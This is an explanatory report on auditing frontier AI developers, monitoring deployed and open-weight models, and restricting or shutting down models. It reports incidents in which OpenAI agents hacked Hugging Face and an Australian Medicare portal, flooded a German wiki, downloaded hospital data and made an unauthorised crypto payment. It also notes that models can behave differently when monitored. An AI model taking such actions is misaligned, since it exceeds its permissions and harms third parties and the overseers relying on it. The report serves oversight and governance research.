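The auditor and the company first agree on a scope. In July and August 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven specific questions about the agents' behaviour. It does not cover OpenAI's own investigation or plans for preventing another attack. The narrow scope was a sensible way to establish the facts quickly, but the investigation wasn't an audit in the strict sense, because the investigators did not assess OpenAI against a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something important.

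Choosing a standard is difficult because frontier AI does not yet have generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports little consensus on how outside evaluators should work or what should happen to their results. Auditors can use the company's own policy instead, but then a company with a weak policy can easily pass. Whatever the standard, auditors should write down their questions and measures before they see any results, so that they can't adjust them to fit.

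The auditor then needs access to gather evidence. This may mean repeating some of the developer's tests, attacking the safeguards, reading records of decisions and interviewing staff. The developer shouldn't see the auditor's test questions, since it could train the model to answer them. The auditor also has to confirm that the model it is examining is the one customers use.

The auditor should state in the finding what they left out and how confident they are. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and would put its objections on the record. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

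The company's board would normally receive the full report and the public a shorter or redacted version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting developers remove only sensitive information and having the evaluator say whether the missing parts matter to the conclusions. OpenAI had broader rights over METR's report. It could remove anything that wasn't already public, except METR's description of the scope and terms of its work. METR stated publicly that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted a removal.

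Finally, someone has to check whether the company acts on the findings, because it can publish a critical audit and change nothing. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company make a senior employee responsible for follow-up, send serious unresolved problems to its board, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss experiment, readers could at least see how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI reported adopting.

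### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion based on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to draw out; staff who ignore the written rules; deliberate concealment |
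| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; a partial view of the model's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, staff and records, with continuous monitoring | The company's claims are very probably true, and it has hidden no large training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware |
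| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even on the assumption that it would try to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not safety, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The most important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because at AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and might one day help the United States and China check compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

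Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so cost alone is a poor reason for a large company to refuse an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

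### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a system and study the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that such testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible request. The auditor also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, so a model may look safe only because the filter works.

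White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train the model further. The auditor can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to make the model fail, which is usually faster than guessing. Further training can reveal harmful abilities that safety training hid but did not remove.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but the next question might produce a different result. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence than similar answers that the model won't treat them differently.

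Documents, code and training data can show where a problem came from and how the company dealt with it, including whether managers ignored a warning, which the weights can't show. For example, they may reveal which dangers the developer never tested for, or that the people who rated the model's answers were unrepresentative.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because the system's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves. Black-box access also carries less risk of a leak than deeper access does.

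Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much deeper access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Access to one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, and further layers mattered much less.

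This suggests that an auditor who can't see inside a model may be able to compensate with more queries, but not if the company might be faking the answers. The first two tasks used very small models, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send requests did not.

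Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. International nuclear inspectors already work on site under comparable conditions.

### What internal audit adds

Many companies outside AI have an internal audit function, a team that checks how the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could do the same. The main advantages are that internal auditors can follow a problem all year and can look at unreleased models and security plans that the company would hesitate to show outsiders. They also give the board information that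 hasn't come through the managers who want to launch a product.

An internal audit team could consist of employees, outside contractors or both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team led by an employee, who can give the outside specialists only the sensitive information they need. But the company still pays the auditors and decides what to publish. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Internal auditors could keep the records and do the routine checks that an outside auditor would later use.

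### The White House accord and recent evaluations

On 29 September 2026 the White House presented a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord had no deadlines until officials met the six signatories in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

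Each company has until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date, it should form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

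These pledges don't set a date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract. The auditor may also start a month before the company has minimum standards for its controls. Starting early could be useful if the auditor gets to comment on the standards, but until they exist the auditor will have to rely mainly on the company's existing policies.

Most outside evaluators have so far tested models through an API, so they have learned little about how a company uses AI internally. Charnock and colleagues describe two recent exceptions, which they call embedded assessments because the evaluators worked inside the company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that evaluators with inside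 access can find problems they would miss when testing through an API, although the exercise covered only part of the monitoring.

The three investigators had six days on site at OpenAI, which had planned for two but invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data. They received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. However, they couldn't query the main model in the attack or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR has since set out what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this includes being able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

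The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months.

### How audits fail

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. A fee that doesn't depend on the finding helps, but the auditor may still hope for another contract. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading auditors by independence, from companies that review themselves, through outside firms the company hires, to third parties such as regulators. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors.

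Refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for its experiments. It also needs companies to keep giving it access. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. Few auditors would be so open about this, but any evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill faces the same pressure.

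The shortage of experts makes it harder to keep audits independent. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and still own shares in those companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company, but let team members who own shares contribute if they disclose them. Outside researchers who probe a company's models without permission can lose their access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

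Audit findings can also become outdated quickly. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to become outdated first, followed by findings about access controls and monitoring, and then findings about who makes decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's successor within three months, so a three-month audit that began on Astra's launch day would have ended after the successor was out.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the conditions under which its findings hold, such as a particular model version and filter setting, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. This would prevent companies from advertising old results, but someone would have to decide which changes matter, because audits would soon expire if every small update cancelled them.

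### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also rely on employees being willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

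The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

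The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reason to fire people who share confidential information, but it can also use confidentiality as a pretext. Either way, employees who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will probably say less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what staff may discuss, and telling the staff. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for employees to report concerns to auditors.

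### What public weights change

Public weights give every outside auditor white-box access to the model, and the developer can't choose the questions or redact the results. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, used four open-weight models in their lie-detection experiment. Public weights also make it easier for audits to be independent, because researchers who have never dealt with the developer can check an auditor's findings about the model.

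But the weights reveal little about the developer, so an auditor still needs its cooperation to learn whether it followed its own policy. Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for models with private weights and say that only part of it applies to open ones. AAL-3, for example, requires continuous monitoring of how the company deploys its models, and no auditor can monitor every downloaded copy.

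The auditor of an open-weight model can publish a digital fingerprint of the exact files the audit covers. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so users can check that their copy matches. Users of a hosted model have to rely on the company or the auditor to confirm that the audited version is the one answering their requests.

However, the finding doesn't automatically extend to derivatives, the models that people make by changing or further training the original. An audit of the original GLM-5.3 files, for example, would cover none of the compressed versions on Hugging Face. Compression may change a model's behaviour very little, whereas further training can remove its refusals altogether. An auditor could test the most popular derivatives, but anyone can make another the next day. A seller could also mislead buyers by truthfully advertising a derivative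 as based on an audited model.

Findings about external safeguards similarly apply only to the developer's own service and to hosting providers that run the same filter with the same settings, not to copies that people run without a filter. For an open-weight model, the auditor should therefore report separately what the model does without any external safeguards.

Making weights public weakens an auditor's follow-up more than any other part of the audit. When the developer hosts the model, the auditor can check that the developer has corrected a flaw for all users, but when the weights are public, users may ignore the corrected version. The auditor can warn careful users by withdrawing approval from the flawed version, but this won't stop anyone who wants the flaw.

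Public weights also make it harder for auditors to decide what to publish. With a hosted model, an auditor can report a new jailbreak privately and describe it publicly after it is fixed. With an open-weight model, a public description helps hosting providers and other defenders protect their systems, but attackers can use it against every copy that still has the flaw. Keeping the details secret protects those copies only until someone else finds the same jailbreak, and meanwhile the people running the model don't know they need to protect themselves.

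## Monitoring use after release

After releasing a model, the developer needs to know how people use it and whether it does things nobody asked for. A developer that hosts its model can collect this information directly, but must still find a few dangerous conversations among millions of ordinary ones, and someone then has to act on them.

### From account to decision

Monitoring begins when a user opens an account. The developer may ask only for an email address, or it may check the user's identity before allowing riskier uses. Identity checks let the developer link one person's conversations and make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

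The developer logs each request and answer, with the account and the time. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, the logs also need to include the commands it ran and the websites it visited, because its final answer may not mention them. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, score each conversation for signs of abuse. Human reviewers read some of the high-scoring conversations and decide whether they show abuse.

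Reviewers can also look for patterns across accounts. If they find twenty accounts preparing the same fraud, the developer can describe the operation in a threat report for other companies or the public. Incident reports come from users, victims or researchers who tell the developer about harm that its own systems missed.

Finally, the alert or report has to reach someone with the authority to respond. That person's options range from watching one account more closely to withdrawing the model. The developer should decide in advance who that person is, how quickly they must respond and who takes over when they are unavailable.

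### One real alert in a thousand

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a hosted model, and 100 of these are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. Most alerts are false even though the classifier is accurate, because there are about a million harmless conversations for every harmful one.

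If a reviewer needed five minutes for each alert, the developer would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to read them all. Closing every flagged account automatically would avoid this work but lock out about a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one. The developer could also make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the 100.

Adding a second stage works better. Suppose a slower and more capable model reads the flagged conversations in full, and passes on 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 86 true alerts and 1,000 false ones remain, so roughly one in 13 is real and 11 or 12 reviewers can read them all. Running the slower model on every conversation would cost about 1,000 times as much. But the two stages together miss 14 or 15 harmful conversations a day, compared with five for the classifier alone. OpenAI's safeguards for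 GPT-6 Astra also work in two stages.

The second stage helps only if it doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes, so it should use information that the classifier lacks, such as the account's history. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts with ten each, and ten of these accounts produce all the harmful ones. If false alerts occurred at random, about 450 innocent accounts would trigger two or more in a day, and all ten dangerous accounts almost certainly would. Reviewers could start with these 460 accounts and skip most of the 100,000 alerts. In practice, false alerts aren't random, because a virologist or a security tester may set off the classifier every day. But if the developer has checked who its users are, a reviewer can see why such an account keeps triggering alerts.

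### Privacy and other unsolved problems

The developer has to scan all 100 million conversations, including those about illnesses, marriages and company secrets, to find 100 harmful ones. In the example, its staff also read about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. The developer can reduce the intrusion by studying only summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio, but staff then see less detail about any one case and cannot establish what a user intended.

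*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off among many other problems. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, was written for CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities, and sorts monitoring into six areas.

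| Area | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|
| Function: does the system still work as intended? | Few agreed baselines or reliable answers to compare results with; gradual decline is hard to notice |
| Operation: does the service run steadily? | Logs lie scattered across many computers; some costs are indirect |
| Human factors: how do people and the system affect each other? | Companies know little about who their users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour |
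| Security: can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance: does the system follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service; the rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts: does the system benefit people? | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people; the effects of open-weight models are hard to follow |

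Other problems affect all six areas. Companies have no trusted standards for what to measure, and workshop participants said it was often unclear what to do once a system had detected something odd. Human reviewers can't keep up when a company adds users quickly, and qualified staff are hard to find. Monitoring is expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and companies under pressure to release products have little incentive to pay for it or to publish what they find.

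Information also fails to pass between organisations. A developer doesn't know how a business customer uses its model unless the customer monitors that use and shares the results. Logs may contain personal data that the developer cannot legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even if an incident report omits the user's name, the times and details in it could help someone identify them. Existing incident databases each apply their own criteria, and much of what they record depends on news coverage.

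Rao and colleagues list what practitioners find difficult, but they don't measure how often monitoring fails. Their literature review also ended in June 2025, a year before several failures involving OpenAI's own agents.

### What OpenAI did not see in time

OpenAI had more control over these agents than a developer has over most released models, because it was training or testing them itself. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was a failure of judgement, since the alert had reached people who could act on it. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no alert reached the researchers running the evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how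 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week later.

Outsiders made another episode public in early September, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It soon published reports of six incidents, the first under that framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

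By 16 October OpenAI's list had grown to 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The AI model that graded its work did not consistently flag this as a problem, so a second stage that relies on AI can fail too. In another case, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

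The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

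OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The agency did not notice OpenAI's email until the day after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

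These agents were internal, so the incidents are only weak evidence about how well OpenAI monitors its customers. But the incidents show that a company can run a model on its own computers and keep the logs without knowing what the model has done. The logs eventually let OpenAI find the Medicare breach. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as a privacy rule might require for customers' conversations, the August review would have come too late. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

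### Where the chain breaks for open weights

Once someone downloads a copy of a model, the developer loses almost every step that it would use to monitor a hosted one.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The developer knows at least the account | There is no account |
| Log | The developer records requests, answers and actions | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to keep a log and who sees it |
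| Classifier | Scans every conversation | Users can leave it out |
| Human review | Staff read flagged conversations | Staff have nothing to read |
| Threat report | Investigators can link accounts and conversations | Investigators have only the harm that is visible from outside |
| Incident report | The developer can compare the report with its logs | The person reporting may not know which model or version caused the harm |
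| Decision | The developer can restrict an account or the whole service | The developer can warn people and publish a corrected version |

In the invented example, the developer of an open-weight model would receive none of the 95 true alerts or 100,000 false ones. It also wouldn't know whether people had 100,000 or 100 million conversations a day with its model, because nobody counts the copies. Tse and colleagues point out that it can't trace a case of misuse to a source either. The developer or a hosting provider can monitor hosted copies, but this misses the users who most want to avoid attention.

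Developers and researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. Each source of it answers a narrower question than a log would.

### Download figures and maps of derivatives

Distribution platforms publish download counts for models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Researchers can use these counts to see which models are popular and when interest suddenly rises, which helps them decide which models to test first. As with GLM-5.3, the counts don't show how many people use a model, because a company's servers may download the same files hundreds of times, while one copy may serve a million people or be shared outside the platform.

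Researchers can learn a little more from downloads of particular versions. People have published thousands of open-weight language models that they trained specifically to disable the models' safeguards. A rise in downloads of these versions would indicate growing demand for unrestricted models, but the people downloading them might be safety researchers, novelists or criminals.

Researchers can find such versions by mapping which models were made from which others. For *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected public information in October 2025 on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories, the pages on which people publish models. They used labels, descriptions and names to work out which models each one was made from, and found 1,033,781 links. After having a language model check a sample of 417 repositories, they estimated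 that about 94% of their links were correct and that they had found about 94% of the links they should have.

Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used model can spread to many applications at once. When somebody discovers such a flaw, a map like this at least shows the original developer which published derivatives to check and whom to warn.

But the map contains only what people publish and describe, so it leaves out private derivatives. A company can also build a product on an open-weight model without mentioning it. *Output derivatives clause*, a post on a mailing list about open-source licences, gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. Many data sets on Hugging Face omit which model generated them, so the map may also miss models trained on another model's answers.

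### Whether restrictions on use survive

A developer may forbid certain uses in its licence and hope that people who make derivatives will pass the rule on. Many developers set no such rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models had permissive licences, mostly standard ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which do not restrict how people use a model. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on use.

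Xu and colleagues tested whether such rules remain visible as people repeatedly adapt a model. They followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models that had restrictions on harmful uses and no known parent, through up to ten steps of adaptation. At each step, a program searched the public licence information for prohibitions, such as a ban on military use or surveillance. On 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified, the program was right 95% of the time.

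The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of models for which the public evidence was good enough to judge their status. That share was 38% after one step, fluctuated around 50% over the next three, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call the seventh step the governance horizon because the share there drops below 20%, a cut-off they chose. Moving the cut-off to 10% or 30% changed the horizon by at most one step.

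Derivative models lose their licence restrictions mainly because many people publish them without usable licence information. A retrained or compressed model keeps the original's abilities, but the licence reaches the next user only if someone restates it. Merging models adds a smaller problem. When only some of the parent models had restrictions, 6.6% of the merged models had a more permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions.

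Software seems to do better. Licences for Python software packages became less strict over the first two steps, then roughly levelled off. Packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, which makes those dependencies easier to trace. The comparison is loose because Xu and colleagues scored how strict the software licences were, but for AI models they scored only whether there were restrictions.

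They also simulated ways to repair the records. A rule that derivatives inherit their parents' restrictions did not change the horizon when the platform applied it to fewer than half of the models with missing information, because many families had no stated licence to inherit. Requiring people to declare a licence for every model, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. When the platform applied this rule to 75% of these models, the average horizon rose to about 20 steps, although the result varied widely between simulations.

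The study covers only documentation on one platform and doesn't measure how people behave. A legal duty may continue after the licence text disappears, and criminals can ignore licences. This kind of tracking can help a careful company find out which rules apply to its model, but it can't detect whether anyone breaks them.

### Marks in weights and in output

When somebody doesn't disclose which model they used, a developer can look for a fingerprint in the weights. This fingerprint should survive changes to the model, unlike the file fingerprint that an auditor can publish. One method trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, so the developer can test a suspicious service by asking it that question. Another hides a faint pattern in the weights, but checking for it requires access to the suspicious model's weights. Researchers can also compare two models' weights statistically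 to judge whether they were trained independently, which works even if nobody planted a fingerprint.

These methods can provide evidence that a product contains a particular open-weight model, which would help in cases like the one alleged against Cursor. But they work only once someone has a model to test, so they can't find private copies or count how many exist. They also can't identify who is using the model, since everyone who downloads the public files gets the same mark. A developer that gives approved users separate copies could mark each copy differently and trace a leak, but this stops being useful once the weights are public. A mark strong enough to survive changes to the model may also be easier to notice.

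Developers can also ask for a cryptographic record, called a proof of training, that a model went through a particular training process. This could help a hospital confirm where its supplier's model came from, but it would do little against a supplier who declines to provide the record.

Output watermarks mark what a model produces. A common method for text secretly divides the available words into two halves at each step and makes the model favour one half. Suppose 140 of the 200 words in a text come from the favoured halves. Ordinary writing would contain about 100, and would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million times. In a 20-word message, the same proportion would be 14 words, which happens by chance about 6% of the time. A watermark can therefore identify a long article much more reliably than a short phishing message.

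The developer of a hosted model can apply the watermark to every answer, but a person running an open-weight model can switch off the program that adds it. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues note that people can remove this too, by training the model further or editing its weights. Watermarks can help a platform label material from people who don't mind the label or don't know about it, but a missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

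### Reports from outside and evidence from hosted models

Some misuse is discovered because other people see the result. *Open Technical Problems* says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for generating images of child sexual abuse, citing work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, and others. Investigators can find these images without access to anyone's logs. The researchers who uncovered the posts on the German wiki also worked from traces that the agents had left on somebody else's site.

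Community reports can also reveal flaws in a model, such as a dangerous answer that many users notice. They are much less likely to reveal misuse that leaves no public trace, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. The victim of a fraud may never know that the criminal used AI, let alone which model. Rao and colleagues add that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

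The remaining source of evidence is misuse of hosted models with similar abilities. Their developers can see what people attempt, which requests recur and which tactics are new, and can publish this in threat reports. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so defenders can use these reports to anticipate what people will soon be able to do with downloaded copies, though not to tell whether anyone is already doing it.

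Assuming that misuse is equally common on hosted and open-weight models is also risky. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with an open-weight model. At the hosted model's rate of one harmful conversation in a million, ten of these would be harmful. But suppose the hosted model's developer stops 80 of its 100 harmful conversations a day, and half of those 80 move to the open-weight model. The open-weight model would then have 50 harmful conversations a day, five times the estimate. Legitimate users also move, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused its requests, and they would lower the rate of misuse. Nobody knows how many malicious or legitimate users have moved to any real open-weight model.

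## Restricting, rolling back and shutting down a model

Once staff decide that an alert is real, they have to choose how much of the service to withdraw. Switching off the whole model stops further use most reliably, but it also cuts off every customer using it properly. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes smaller steps and a procedure for choosing among them. Much of the procedure comes from how companies respond to cyberattacks.

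### Five kinds of restriction

A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a model after release. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what they use it for or which capabilities are available, or can shut the model down.

| Correction | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account or group; restrict the model to an approved list | A blocked person may return under another name |
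| Limits on frequency | Cap the requests per hour, the number of users or the number of applications built on the model | No protection where a single answer can do the harm |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers; shorten the text the model can handle at once; stop customers from training it further; restrict what it does by itself | Legitimate users lose the capability too |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut the model off from the web and other tools; offer narrower versions | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
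| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut the power; destroy the files; bar its return until outsiders have reviewed it | Everyone loses the service |

Developers can combine these restrictions, for example by letting outside auditors continue training a model while withdrawing that option from everyone else. An approved list is especially useful when the developer doesn't know who the attackers are, because the developer can cut off everyone except customers it has already checked.

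How well a restriction works depends on the threat. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 requests and the developer caps each account at 100 an hour. An attacker with one account needs 100 hours, which gives reviewers about four days to notice. An attacker with 50 accounts needs two hours, so the cap works poorly without identity checks. The cap does nothing against someone who needs a single answer, and a filter would work better in that case.

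Developers can try to remove a dangerous capability instead of relying on filtering. But O'Brien, Ee and Williams acknowledge that one common method, further training based on people's ratings of the model's answers, only steers the model away from dangerous answers and leaves the capability in place.

The paper's framework covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which people use through an interface that the developer or another company controls. It does not apply to open-source models. The paper calls restrictions on models with public weights, such as BLOOM and Llama 2, "largely unenforceable". Its first recommendation is therefore that developers keep control over access and contractually require any partner holding the weights to carry out corrections too.

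One of their invented scenarios shows how public weights can also make a hosted model harder to protect. Somebody leaks the weights of a capable model, and people use it to write attacks that get past the filters of a stronger hosted model. The host can't fix the weaknesses fast enough, so it withdraws its model. It considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Using one model to write attacks on another is realistic, since OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way.

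### From preparation to follow-up

The procedure has four phases: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. In preparation, the developer decides which events will trigger a correction, what the correction will be and who may order it. In one of the paper's examples, on biological weapons, the trigger is clear evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar means. Managers then hold an emergency meeting and restrict the model to customers whose work is critical to safety. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of the model until the developer has fixed the problem. This trigger comes very late, because the user may already have the design. A developer would also need earlier triggers, such as a test result showing that the model has become much better at virology.

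Customers who depend on the model also have to prepare. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want contracts to allow corrections and to require a fallback wherever an interruption could be dangerous. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Customers would need to practise using it, since staff who have not done a job for a year may no longer do it well.

Analysts first check monitoring alerts to rule out false alarms and authorised security tests. They then pass serious cases to the head of the security team, who can call an emergency meeting or take the matter to the company's chief information security officer.

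In the execution phase, the developer first contains the incident and then repairs its cause. Containment may require only closing one account. If the account's user has already circulated a pathogen design, it is too late to contain that incident, but restricting access can still prevent another. The repair may involve retraining the model and checking that the change has not created new problems. Meanwhile, the developer warns the authorities and other companies whose models may have the same flaw. It contacts safety-critical customers first so they can switch to their fallbacks.

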